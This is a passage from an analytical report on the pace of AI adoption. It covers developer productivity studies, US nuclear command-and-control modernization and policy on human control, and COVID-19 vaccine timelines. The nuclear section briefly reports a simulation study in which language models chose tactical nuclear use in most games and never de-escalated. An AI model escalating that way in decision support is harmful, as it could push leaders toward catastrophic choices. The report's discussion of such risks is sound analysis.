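where y is the number of pull requests a developer submits in a month. The developer effect absorbs lasting differences between people, and the month effect absorbs anything that changed for everyone at once, such as the announcement. β₁ measures the immediate jump on adoption, and β₂ the further gain as use accumulates.

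Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. In the model, AI accounts for a smaller factor, 1.46. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and then kept rising with use. The company took ten months to reach its target, even with no limit on spending per developer. Its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI. Two other statistical methods give estimates of only about 14 and 18 percent, neither significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

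Adoption raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference. If age does explain it, hospitals and utilities that depend on old software should expect smaller gains than a young software company.

Code review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that human reviewers commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The company didn't reverse merged changes more often, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But the researchers could not see defects in changes that were never reversed, or how much the added code was worth to customers.

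*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how AI tools affect both the writing of code and the release of software. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matches each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, and finally agents that work alone made 180 percent more commits (saved changes to code) and worked on 50 percent more projects, but published only 30 percent more releases.

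A study of four large app marketplaces found that the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any marketplace. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study excludes software that companies write for their own use, so it may miss some of AI's benefit.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which means that more of one input makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. A simple version of such a model, with equal weights, is

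Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is output, A is the work AI speeds up and H is human effort, all starting at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21 percent. Even unlimited A raises it by only 26 percent while H stays at 1. The equal weights are for illustration, but the ceiling is a general feature of this kind of model. It can rise only if people do more at the later stages or AI takes over those stages too.

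The software company let AI review most of its code within months. Developers can usually reverse a bad change, so the company could tolerate some mistakes. A hospital that gives the wrong drug often can't reverse the harm, and neither can a grid operator whose switching error damages a transformer. Human checks are likely to last longer in such settings, and they will limit the gains from using AI in earlier steps.

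### Where mistakes are costly

Census Bureau figures by sector only partly support the idea that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical work. At the end of 2025, according to Allen, about 33 percent of firms in professional services and 30 percent in finance had adopted AI, compared with roughly 12 percent in manufacturing. Health care and social assistance should lag if the idea is right, but its adoption rate was 27.6 percent in early October 2026, three points above the average for all firms.

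That comparison doesn't show how fast clinical AI is spreading. It counts a clinic that uses a chatbot to write job advertisements as an adopter, just like one that uses AI to read scans. The sector also includes child care centers. Its nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care, according to Kent Applied. To learn how much AI affects treatment, researchers would have to count the decisions about patients that involve AI.

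Evidence on high-stakes decisions is older and points more clearly toward delay. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 cases in which machine learning was used to predict how individuals would behave or what would happen to them, many in public bodies such as courts and child-protection agencies. Most of these systems relied on simple statistical models that were decades old. Few used more complex machine learning, and none used the transformers behind today's chatbots. Staff can inspect a simple formula more easily and anticipate more of its errors.

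The list shows which techniques agencies trusted to make predictions about people. It doesn't show how many officials now use language models to draft letters or summarize files, which is a much easier kind of adoption. The Census Bureau's survey doesn't either, because it covers businesses, not health departments, regulators or armed forces.

### What three years of data imply about decades

Firms have so far forecast their own AI adoption fairly well six months ahead, though they were too optimistic in 2023. According to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis comparison reported by the trade publication TechInformed, just over 20 percent of businesses in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

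Longer forecasts depend heavily on the assumed shape of the adoption curve. If the share of firms using AI follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, the rise from 17.3 to 24.6 percent in eleven months implies that half of all firms will use AI around the end of 2028 and 90 percent in about 2033. A straight line through the same figures reaches half in late 2029. On this measure, a lag of several decades looks unlikely for businesses as a whole, although some small firms may never want AI, so the ceiling may be below 100 percent.

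The data on work hours are consistent with a much wider range of dates. A logistic curve through the rise from 4.1 to 6.3 percent reaches half of all work hours in about 2036, while a straight line gets there in the late 2050s. Both fit the two figures exactly and will stay close together for another year or two. Half of all hours may also be the wrong threshold, since a few minutes of AI use could change an important decision while hours of drafting with AI could have no effect.

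Better models could speed up adoption on either curve, and a serious accident could slow it. The data come from ordinary workplaces and from tools far weaker than transformative AI, so they are only indirect evidence of how quickly missile forces, vaccine regulators or power companies would adopt it.

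## Nuclear command systems and their replacement cycles

Governments own their nuclear forces, keep much about them secret, and use some of the equipment for half a century or more. The fullest public record is for the United States, which is replacing its nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers, along with the systems that control them. New hardware there takes decades to arrive. Software for analysts and planners can arrive much sooner, so AI could influence nuclear decisions long before any missile system contains it.

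Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, links, command posts and procedures through which leaders detect attacks and direct nuclear forces. Under the American system's "always/never" rule, crews must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, and nobody must ever be able to launch or detonate a weapon without one. In *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Cortino and Murphy (2026) note that these two demands are in tension. A change that helps an order get through a damaged network may also make an unauthorized order easier to send. Any AI system added to NC3 would have to meet both demands.

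### From warning to launch

If an adversary fired intercontinental missiles at the United States, they would arrive in less than thirty minutes. In that time, people and machines would have to work through six steps:

1. *Sense.* Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missiles in flight.
2. *Assess.* A warning network combines the data, and officers judge whether an attack is under way.
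3. *Confer.* A command center connects the president with senior advisers and commanders.
4. *Decide.* The president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, chooses whether and how to respond.
5. *Transmit.* Command posts send the order in code over several routes, including land lines, satellites and aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submarines.
6. *Execute.* Crews in launch centers, submarines and bombers check that the order is authentic and carry it out.

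The warning network guards against false alarms by drawing on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, an approach officials call *dual phenomenology*. This safeguard depends on the two sources not sharing a fault. As an illustration, if each source gives a false indication in one of every 1,000 periods of observation and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together in one period in a million. If a single AI program interpreted both sets of data and made a mistake of its own in one period in 10,000, false alarms that appear to come from both sources would be about a hundred times as common, even though the program errs less often than either sensor. An AI system that improves each sensor separately could therefore still weaken the network if it processed the data from both.

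### The age of the equipment

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is a collection of systems that the armed services built up over decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Gebara, the Air Force general in charge of nuclear integration, counts "over 150" in his testimony *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities* (2026), presumably because he draws the boundaries differently. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that sustaining and modernizing NC3 would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

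The table combines dates from Cortino and Murphy, Gebara, the Congressional Research Service, and Hays's *On the Precipice* (2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists.

| Component | In service since | Planned replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Missile-warning satellites (SBIRS) | 2011 | Next-Gen OPIR satellites, with a first launch due in 2026 |
| PAVE PAWS warning radars | Around 1980 | Periodic upgrades |
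| Hardened communications satellites (AEHF) | 2010 | Evolved Strategic Satcom, in the 2030s |
| E-4B airborne command center | 1970s | E-4C, in the mid to late 2030s |
| E-6B relay and launch-control aircraft | 1989, as the E-6A | E-130J for the submarine relay, from the late 2020s; launch-control aircraft still in early planning |
| Minuteman III missiles and launch centers | 1970 | Sentinel, from the early 2030s |

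The communications satellites show how long it can take to adopt a technology that already works. The first AEHF satellite reached orbit in 2010, but the Pentagon completed the move from the older Milstar satellites only in 2025, according to Gebara. Part of the delay arose because bombers and command posts need compatible terminals to use the satellites. In March 2026 the Air Force was still running a program to fit AEHF terminals to its B-52 bombers.

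The E-6B aircraft relays orders to submarines, and its crew can launch Minuteman missiles if the launch centers on the ground are out of action. The Navy's new E-130J will take over only the submarine relay. In November 2025 the Pentagon moved responsibility for replacing the airborne command post, a mission known as Looking Glass, from the Navy to the Air Force, which has only begun to plan an aircraft for it. The Navy is upgrading the E-6B to last until 2038.

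### Minuteman III and Sentinel

The replacement of the Minuteman III missile is the best-documented case of delay. Besides replacing the missile with the new Sentinel, the Air Force has to replace all of the Minuteman system's more than 600 facilities across five states, including silos and command bunkers. *National Security Snapshot* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes what went wrong.

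In 2024 the Air Force told Congress that Sentinel's costs had risen past a threshold in the Nunn-McCurdy law, which requires the Pentagon to review programs that run far over budget. A senior Pentagon official then withdrew the program's "Milestone B" approval, which allows a major weapon to move into full development. The Air Force has put the cost at $141 billion or more, and GAO considers that estimate uncertain. The first test flight has been delayed by about four years and is now expected in March 2028.

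Software is another source of delay. Despite years of work, the Air Force and its contractors have not settled the software's design or how to measure progress on it. Program officials have doubted that the main contractor can finish in time. AI coding tools might help, but writing code is only part of the work.

The program has since made some progress. In 2025 contractors tested the first two rocket stages and assembled a complete missile for ground tests. The Air Force also decided to build new silos instead of refurbishing the old ones, which it expects to make costs easier to predict. In April 2026 Gebara told Congress that he expected a new Milestone B decision by the end of the year and an initial capability in the early 2030s. The missile will first fly in 2028, so Cortino and Murphy's date of 2029 for the start of the replacement looks too early.

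Minuteman III missiles have to stay on alert until Sentinel is ready. GAO found that the Air Force might need to operate them through 2050, 14 years longer than planned and 80 years after the missile entered service. The Air Force launches several Minuteman missiles a year to check that they still work, so it needs enough spare parts for two more decades of tests as well as for the missiles on alert. GAO also found that the Air Force had no risk management plan for the transition.

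The United States has built solid-fuel intercontinental missiles since the early 1960s, so this delay comes from the time a government takes to replace a very large installation, not from waiting for an invention. The delay is a good guide to any use of AI that depends on new silos, aircraft or satellites, but a much weaker guide to programs that run on computers an agency already has. Sentinel could shorten some later lags, because its officials expect a modular design that they can change as technology evolves.

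### Why replacement takes so long

A nuclear force has to keep operating while its systems are replaced. The Air Force must keep Minuteman III on alert while it builds Sentinel, train guards for both, and avoid any gap between them. A company can tolerate a week of problems with new accounting software, but if a president can't reach the submarines for a week, the country has lost part of its deterrent.

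Upgrades also interfere with one another. One program for modernizing the B-52 bomber removes a radio to make room for parts of another program's new radar. Ten of the 13 B-52 modernization programs have had problems with cost, schedule or performance, according to GAO's *B-52 Bomber* (2026). The bomber entered service in 1955 with an expected life of 20 years, and the Air Force now intends to fly it into the 2050s. The engineers on these upgrades don't consistently use digital design tools, although Pentagon guidance has recommended them since 2023. An organization slow to adopt ordinary engineering software will probably be slow to adopt AI too.

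Certification also adds time, because before a system joins the nuclear chain of command, the Pentagon has to establish that it will work exactly as intended, even under attack, and that it introduces no ambiguity. Hays explains that this process suits closed systems, which engineers can test from end to end. It is much less suited to AI and is also hard to apply to data from large fleets of cheaper satellites, some of them commercial. These satellites may contribute to missile warning before anyone has worked out how to certify them.

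The Pentagon does express reliability in numbers. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, a study for the Nautilus Institute, examines a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear operations, and finds that it treats NC3 as a testable system with a measured reliability. A simple calculation shows how hard that standard would be for an AI warning program to meet. If the program produces false alarms at random at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is

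P(no false alarms) = exp(−λT)

To be 95 percent confident that the program raises false alarms less than once every ten years, testers would need to run it for about 30 years without one. A program that averaged one false alarm every ten years would have only about a 5 percent chance of running that long without one. Testers could shorten the wait by replaying decades of recorded sensor data, and they could simulate attacks. But nobody has a recording of a real nuclear attack to test whether the program would miss one. The same statistics apply to older software, but engineers can read its rules and work out what it will do in cases they have never seen.

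Much of NC3 dates from the analog era, which protects it from some kinds of hacking. Digital replacements are faster and easier to update, but each connection between old and new equipment gives attackers another way in. Congress requires the Pentagon to assess every year whether NC3 could keep operating under cyberattack, and that standard becomes harder for new software to meet as attackers' tools improve.

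Congress controls funding through yearly budgets and conditions on spending. The defense act for fiscal year 2026, for example, withheld certain Air Force funds until the service submitted a plan for buying a new airborne command post. Until 2018, no single commander was responsible for all of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Strategic Command now has that role, but several organizations still share the buying.

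History also supports the view that governments can move quickly. Cortino and Murphy recount that the United States and Canada developed a chain of 57 radar stations around the Arctic in 1955 to warn of Soviet bombers and completed it in 1957. Money, fear and a clear purpose made that possible. After the Cold War, Washington turned to counterterrorism and put off replacing nuclear systems, so today's equipment is old because of neglect as well as technical difficulty. A frightened government could speed up again, as the United States did with wartime aircraft, but it would then do less testing in the field where mistakes are most dangerous.

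### Where AI can enter without new hardware

Computers have been used in nuclear warning since the 1950s, when the SAGE air defense network linked warning stations to the people who directed interceptors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) describes automation and AI as having been integral to nuclear operations for decades. Software that can summarize reports, interpret images and propose plans is new, and it often runs on equipment the armed forces already have.

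AI could enter nuclear command systems most easily through intelligence analysis. A model can sort satellite images of missile bases and flag changes for an analyst to check, without any connection to a launch system. Its output could still influence a president, because an assessment that an adversary is moving its missiles out of garrison affects how leaders interpret a later warning. AI could also help Strategic Command, which keeps plans for many contingencies, by comparing options or checking a plan for conflicts far faster than its staff can. Using AI for maintenance carries the least risk. The Air Force struggles to find parts for the B-52 because some of the original manufacturers no longer exist, and software that predicted failures or found substitutes would help without affecting any decision about war.

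*Decision support* comes closest to the launch order. It includes any tool that gives leaders in a crisis an assessment of what is probably happening or options for responding. Hays points out that data from infrared satellites certified for nuclear warning might by itself justify waking the president, but that it is unclear how much weight to give lower-quality data that AI has combined from many uncertified satellites. Even if the Pentagon kept that data out of the formal warning system, an adviser might still mention it on the call with the president.

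Conventional forces have adopted AI much faster. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports that over the past year most parts of the US military have come to use Anthropic's Claude daily, paired with a military AI platform called Maven. In the War on the Rocks interview *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp explain that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though the Pentagon has begun to use AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack.

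Adoption in conventional forces also has limits. The Army tentatively plans to deliver a new battlefield network to 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but it has no detailed schedule or full cost estimate, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026). RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study of non-nuclear command systems for the British government, finds that old systems, separate stores of data, slow procurement and organizational culture can keep new tools from delivering their benefits. The Pentagon can therefore give thousands of staff a chatbot in months and still need most of a decade to rebuild a battlefield network.

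Strategic Command wants to adopt new technology faster. Its former commander, General Anthony Cotton, told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI to speed up human decision-making and that it needed data scientists and computing platforms at several levels of secrecy. It is also setting up an alliance for companies and universities to work on NC3, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*. The alliance could speed up research, but anything it produced for the nuclear chain of command would still need certification.

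### Law and policy on human control

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy for an "AI-first" military. US policy on nuclear launch, by contrast, limits the use of AI. The United States has set out these limits in three main texts, which differ in scope.

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, an executive branch policy statement, committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to *informing* and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. On a strict reading, that covers warning and advice as well as launch. Section 1638 of the fiscal year 2025 defense act, a statement of policy by Congress, holds that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the checks that an order is genuine and the principle that carrying out a president's order requires positive human action. It doesn't specify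 which uses of AI would break that rule.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the defense act for fiscal year 2027, finished on June 10, 2026. The draft would prohibit using AI or autonomous systems for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it leaves out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a week earlier, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI and autonomous weapons in general. The draft's provisions will become law only if they survive votes in both chambers and negotiations between them, and the president signs the result.

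The committee also wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that AI systems work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. If the cut goes through, the Pentagon may approve AI systems more slowly or test them less thoroughly.

A ban on AI in the launch decision addresses only part of the problem, because a person can make the final decision and still depend on a machine for everything they know about a possible attack. Suppose a screen shows an attack warning with 97 percent confidence, and the president has six minutes to decide and no independent way to check the figure. People tend to trust a machine's output too readily, which psychologists call *automation bias*, and time pressure makes this worse.

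National security practitioners share this worry. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 of them, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology between April and July 2026. Of the 42 who answered the nuclear questions, half thought the risks of putting current or near-term AI into NC3 outweighed the benefits, and 21 percent were positive. Sixty-two percent ranked erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations among the top three dangers, and the same share chose automation bias under time pressure. Several respondents thought traceable programs might earn their trust but generative models such as chatbots could not.

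The sample is small and self-selected, and 21 percent of 42 people is nine. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey. Still, 87 percent of all respondents had worked for the US government, so the results are some evidence of how much resistance AI would meet there. For military AI as a whole, respondents saw the main limits as staff's poor understanding of AI, poorly organized data and slow acquisition, rather than the technology itself.

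An experiment with language models gives another reason for caution about decision support. Computer Weekly reports that Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing sides in simulated nuclear crises. Models engaged in nuclear signaling in 95 percent of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games and GPT-5.2 in 79 percent, and none of the three chose to surrender or de-escalate. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. Any real warning of an attack would also create a deadline. No government proposes to let a chatbot make a president's decisions, and newer models may behave differently. The result matters mostly for advisers who might ask such a model to list a president's options.

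### Russia, China, India and Pakistan

Replacement cycles differ between countries, and so do the opportunities they create to add AI. Gebara reports that Russia claimed in 2024 to have modernized 95 percent of its nuclear forces. If that is true, most of its hardware won't need replacing for a long time, although Russia could still change the software. Russia also has an older automated system, Perimeter or "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union built to send launch orders to the missiles if an attack destroyed the leadership. In most accounts, a small crew in a bunker would make the final decision. One theme of *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast with the former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, is that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

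The argument that slow replacement delays AI adoption is weakest for China, which is expanding its forces as well as renewing them. Gebara puts its arsenal at more than 600 warheads and expects more than 1,000 by 2030. China has built three new missile silo fields and is moving toward a launch-on-warning posture, in which it could fire before incoming missiles land. A country that builds new silos and warning systems can design AI into them instead of adding it to equipment from the 1970s. Launch on warning also leaves less time to detect a false alarm, which makes fast AI analysis more tempting but also makes its errors more dangerous.

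In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is a political commitment with no means of verification, and it covers the decision but not the warning and analysis that inform it. No treaty requires the nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop. No formal agreement has limited American and Russian arsenals since New START expired in February 2026.

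Much less is public about India and Pakistan. In each country, a civilian-led body controls nuclear weapons. India has pledged not to use them first, but Pakistan has made no such pledge. A ballistic missile could cross between them in minutes. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan, and Pakistan did not retaliate. Neither government has published enough to show whether it uses AI in nuclear warning or planning. Both would have good reason to keep such a system secret, so the lack of information is not evidence of slow adoption.

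### Whether slow integration makes nuclear war less likely

Slow integration keeps equipment whose faults people have already found, but some of it is wearing out. A false alarm in 1980 shows the danger of relying on weak old hardware. Early on June 3, displays at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States and, seconds later, 200. Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. Officers checked with the warning center in Colorado, where the satellites and radars had detected nothing, and concluded there was no attack. The false alarm recurred three days later.

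Engineers traced the fault to a failed 46-cent computer chip in the equipment that sent warning messages to other command posts. To test the line, that equipment constantly sent messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip had begun to replace some of the zeros with 2s. The system had no check that would have caught the error. Modern equipment would probably have caught it, so a long delay in replacing such parts adds risk. But an ordinary error check would have been enough, without any AI, and engineers changed the test messages afterward. The habit of comparing the displays with independent sensors prevented a disaster.

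The Soviet Union had the opposite problem three years later, with equipment that was too new. On September 26, 1983, a satellite warning system that had been in service for about a year reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided the report was false, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov relied on his understanding of why a country would attack, which the sensors did not measure. A capable AI might reason the same way, but its designers would have to trust it to overrule the sensors, and the officers would have to trust its judgment when it did.

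The two cases suggest that AI is best used in the near term to find faults and check data, with independent sensors and human assessment left in place. Critics of slow adoption are right that being familiar does not make the old system safe. Hays notes, for instance, that the United States has shut down south-facing warning radars, leaving a gap that newer missiles could exploit. Closing that gap requires more sensors, and AI could help interpret their data, but only after they are bought and installed.

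AI may also change nuclear risk without being used in NC3. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical essay, argues that the main danger lies in "left of launch" operations, which aim to find and disable missiles before anyone fires them. These operations can use the same AI tools that help conventional forces choose targets, so they may spread at the faster pace of conventional military adoption. Vaddi and McGuire discuss a similar possibility at sea, where AI might one day help locate submarines that survive by staying hidden. The evidence for either capability is thin. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* concludes from interviews and exercises that military AI does not by itself make nuclear use more likely, although its speed and opacity leave more room for miscalculation.

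A government that believed, rightly or wrongly, that its missiles were easy to find would have reason to launch earlier in a crisis or to let more officers order a launch. The slow pace of American nuclear modernization would not prevent this, because the pressure would come from tools in an adversary's conventional forces. Rules that cover only the launch decision would not remove that pressure either.

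## Pandemic defense from detection to delivery

A few governments control nuclear weapons, but defense against a pandemic depends on clinics, laboratories, drug companies, regulators, factories and millions of people who decide whether to accept a vaccine. A response usually has eight steps. Someone notices an unusual illness, and laboratories identify the cause. Scientists design a countermeasure (a vaccine, drug or diagnostic test), and volunteers try it in clinical trials. Regulators decide whether to allow it, factories make it, health services distribute it, and people use it. Design took only a small part of the total time for the COVID-19 vaccines.

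### Eleven months to an authorized vaccine

On December 31, 2019, health officials in Wuhan, China, reported a cluster of pneumonia cases, some of which had begun weeks earlier. Chinese scientists identified a new coronavirus, and its genetic sequence became public on January 11, 2020. The usual figures for vaccine speed start from that day, so they leave out the weeks when the virus spread unrecognized.

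The American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine two days later, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. It is an mRNA vaccine, which gives cells temporary instructions for making one of the virus's proteins so that the immune system learns to recognize it. The table shows its progress to first authorization. The later dates come from *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases.

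| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | January 11 to 13 | 2 | Knowledge, most of which already existed |
| First doses and preparation for trials | January 13 to March 16 | 63 | Manufacturing and safety checks |
| Early trials (phases I and II) | March 16 to July 27 | 133 | Biology |
| Large trial (phase III) and emergency authorization | July 27 to December 18 | 144 | Infections among volunteers, then law |

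Designing Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took less than 1 percent of the 342 days it took to reach authorization. If an AI system had designed the same vaccine in a second, authorization would have come on December 16 instead of December 18. Design was quick because scientists had studied the related coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and knew how to hold the key protein in the shape that provokes a strong immune response. The US government had also awarded Moderna up to $125 million in 2016 to develop mRNA vaccines against Zika. For a virus from an unfamiliar family, design could take much longer, and AI could then save far more than two days.

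Moderna made its first batch 42 days after the sequence came out. BioNTech, Pfizer's German partner, adapted a facility it had set up to make cancer treatments and produced its first experimental batches within a week, a step that normally takes months.

Biology set much of the pace of the trials. The body takes two to three weeks to mount a full immune response. Moderna gave its two doses four weeks apart, and its large trial counted cases only from two weeks after the second dose, so no volunteer could add to the main result in less than six weeks. The researchers then had to wait for enough people to fall ill. Suppose N volunteers receive a placebo, each has a chance r of falling ill in a given month, and the researchers need E cases in that group. The wait in months is roughly

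t = E / (N × r)

As an illustration, a vaccine trial that needs 150 cases among 15,000 volunteers would take two months if each volunteer had a 0.5 percent chance of catching the disease each month. If the outbreak faded and the monthly chance dropped to 0.1 percent, it would take ten months. Companies can shorten the wait by enrolling more people or by running trials where the disease is spreading, as AstraZeneca did with its late-stage trials in Brazil and South Africa.

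The COVID-19 vaccines still arrived far sooner than earlier vaccines. Their large trials took about four months, compared with the 26 to 48 months that had been typical. Regulatory filing and review took less than a month instead of about a year. Governments provided enough money for companies to run normally sequential stages in parallel and to start commercial production before they knew whether a vaccine worked. CEPI also found that companies had cut idle time between stages, such as waiting for committees to meet, from about twelve months to less than three weeks.

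Some governments authorized vaccines sooner by requiring less evidence. China authorized Sinopharm's vaccine for emergency use on July 22, 2020 (day 193), and Russia authorized Sputnik V in August, before its phase III trial had begun. Both relied on data about safety and immune response. Britain authorized the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on day 326, after a phase III trial had shown that it prevented disease. CEPI reports that the early approvals caused no evident harm, but regulators could not have known that beforehand, and a harmful vaccine might have damaged trust in later ones.

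### From authorization to vaccination

Britain gave the first dose outside a clinical trial on December 8, 2020, six days after authorizing the vaccine. By then countries had reported almost 70 million cases and about 1.6 million deaths.

Delivery took much longer than authorization. The World Health Organization (WHO) wanted every country to vaccinate 40 percent of its people by the end of 2021, and COVAX, an international vaccine-sharing program, aimed for 20 percent. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) report in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* that the world missed both targets because supplies fell short. COVAX had too little money at first to secure early doses, and some countries banned exports. COVAX had delivered more than 1.84 billion doses to 146 countries by the time CEPI published its report in late 2022, nearly two years after the first authorization.

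Watson and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year, based on officially reported deaths. Delays in delivery therefore led to many deaths. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* models the campaign in Rio de Janeiro, where vaccination began after the city had recorded more than 28,000 deaths. Starting 30 days earlier and vaccinating about a quarter more people each day would have prevented roughly 31,700 deaths, or 45 percent of those expected after the campaign began. This estimate depends on the model, which keeps the vaccine the same and changes only the start date and pace of vaccination.

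Where vaccines were plentiful, lack of trust limited uptake. American health agencies offered an updated COVID-19 booster in the autumn of 2022, but only about 17 percent of the population had taken it by the following May.

### The 100 Days Mission

COVID-19 led CEPI to propose a faster timetable, now known as the 100 Days Mission, which the G7 governments endorsed in 2021. It aims to have vaccines ready for initial authorization and for manufacture at scale within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic pathogen. The mission also covers drugs and diagnostic tests. For vaccines, CEPI allots about five weeks to adapting an existing prototype, eight weeks to testing it in people and one week to emergency approval.

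Eight weeks is too short to wait for trial volunteers to fall ill, so regulators would have to authorize the vaccine based on immune responses, at first only for people at the highest risk, while larger trials continued. CEPI thinks that without this change, the best existing methods would take about 250 to 300 days. To meet the eight-week timetable, developers would also need to enter the outbreak with prototype vaccines for each dangerous virus family, a standing network of trial sites, factories that can switch products within days, early signs in the blood that reliably predict protection, and surveillance good enough to detect the outbreak.

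CEPI's *What will it take?* calculates that if a COVID-19 vaccine had taken 100 days, it would have been available in April 2020, when the world had recorded just over 2 million cases. In a risk model cited by *Pandemic preparedness and response*, vaccinating people within 100 days of a pathogen's discovery reduces the chance of another pandemic as bad as COVID-19 by about 70 percent. That result assumes that countries roll out the vaccine on time, which they failed to do in 2021.

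CEPI's own staff have since written that 100 days would rarely be realistic today. In *Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing*, Kim, Sabet-Azad and colleagues (2025) expect to meet the target only if developers already have a candidate vaccine whose safety and dose they understand. Without one, they estimate at least 150 to 180 days for a pathogen related to known threats and at least 200 to 230 for an unfamiliar one.

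Preparation allowed Rwanda to start vaccinating quickly against Marburg virus in 2024. Health workers began receiving an experimental vaccine within ten days of the government declaring an outbreak, because the Sabin Vaccine Institute already had doses. The campaign needed about 2,700 doses, far fewer than a pandemic would.

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), the latest assessment of progress, concludes that the 100-day target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Research funding for diagnostics, drugs and vaccines fell again in fiscal year 2024. In 2025 the United States closed Project NextGen, which had been developing better COVID-19 vaccines, and a set of research centers for antiviral drugs. Few drug candidates are reaching mid-stage trials, and nobody has properly tested the arrangements for activating a response.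 There was some good news, including nine African drug regulators that now meet a high WHO standard and a new coalition to develop antiviral drugs.

The Secretariat, whose mandate ends in March 2027, exists to promote the mission, so it has reason to stress what is missing. Its main worry, though, is a widening gap between what scientists can do and what governments will pay for and organize, not a shortage of science. Better AI would not close that gap by itself.

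### What AI has changed by 2026

The Secretariat reports that AI is improving vaccine design, the search for new uses of existing drugs, and disease surveillance. It cites CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine and VaxSeer, an MIT system for choosing which flu strains a vaccine should target. It says less about how many days these tools would save in an outbreak.

One of the clearest results in people comes from an existing drug, the arthritis pill baricitinib. Within weeks of the coronavirus sequence appearing, the British company BenevolentAI used its AI tools to search for approved medicines that might help and proposed baricitinib. American regulators authorized it for emergency use in certain COVID-19 patients in November 2020. In 2022 RECOVERY, a British trial with more than 8,000 hospital patients, found that it cut deaths by about 13 percent. Although doctors already knew a lot about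 the drug's safety and factories were already making it, it took about nine months to go from a promising idea to emergency use.

Computer design has also produced a vaccine that reached the public. Researchers at the University of Washington designed the protein particle in SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine, on computers, mostly with software older than today's AI. South Korea approved the vaccine in June 2022, almost two and a half years after the virus's genetic sequence was published, when most South Koreans had already received another vaccine.

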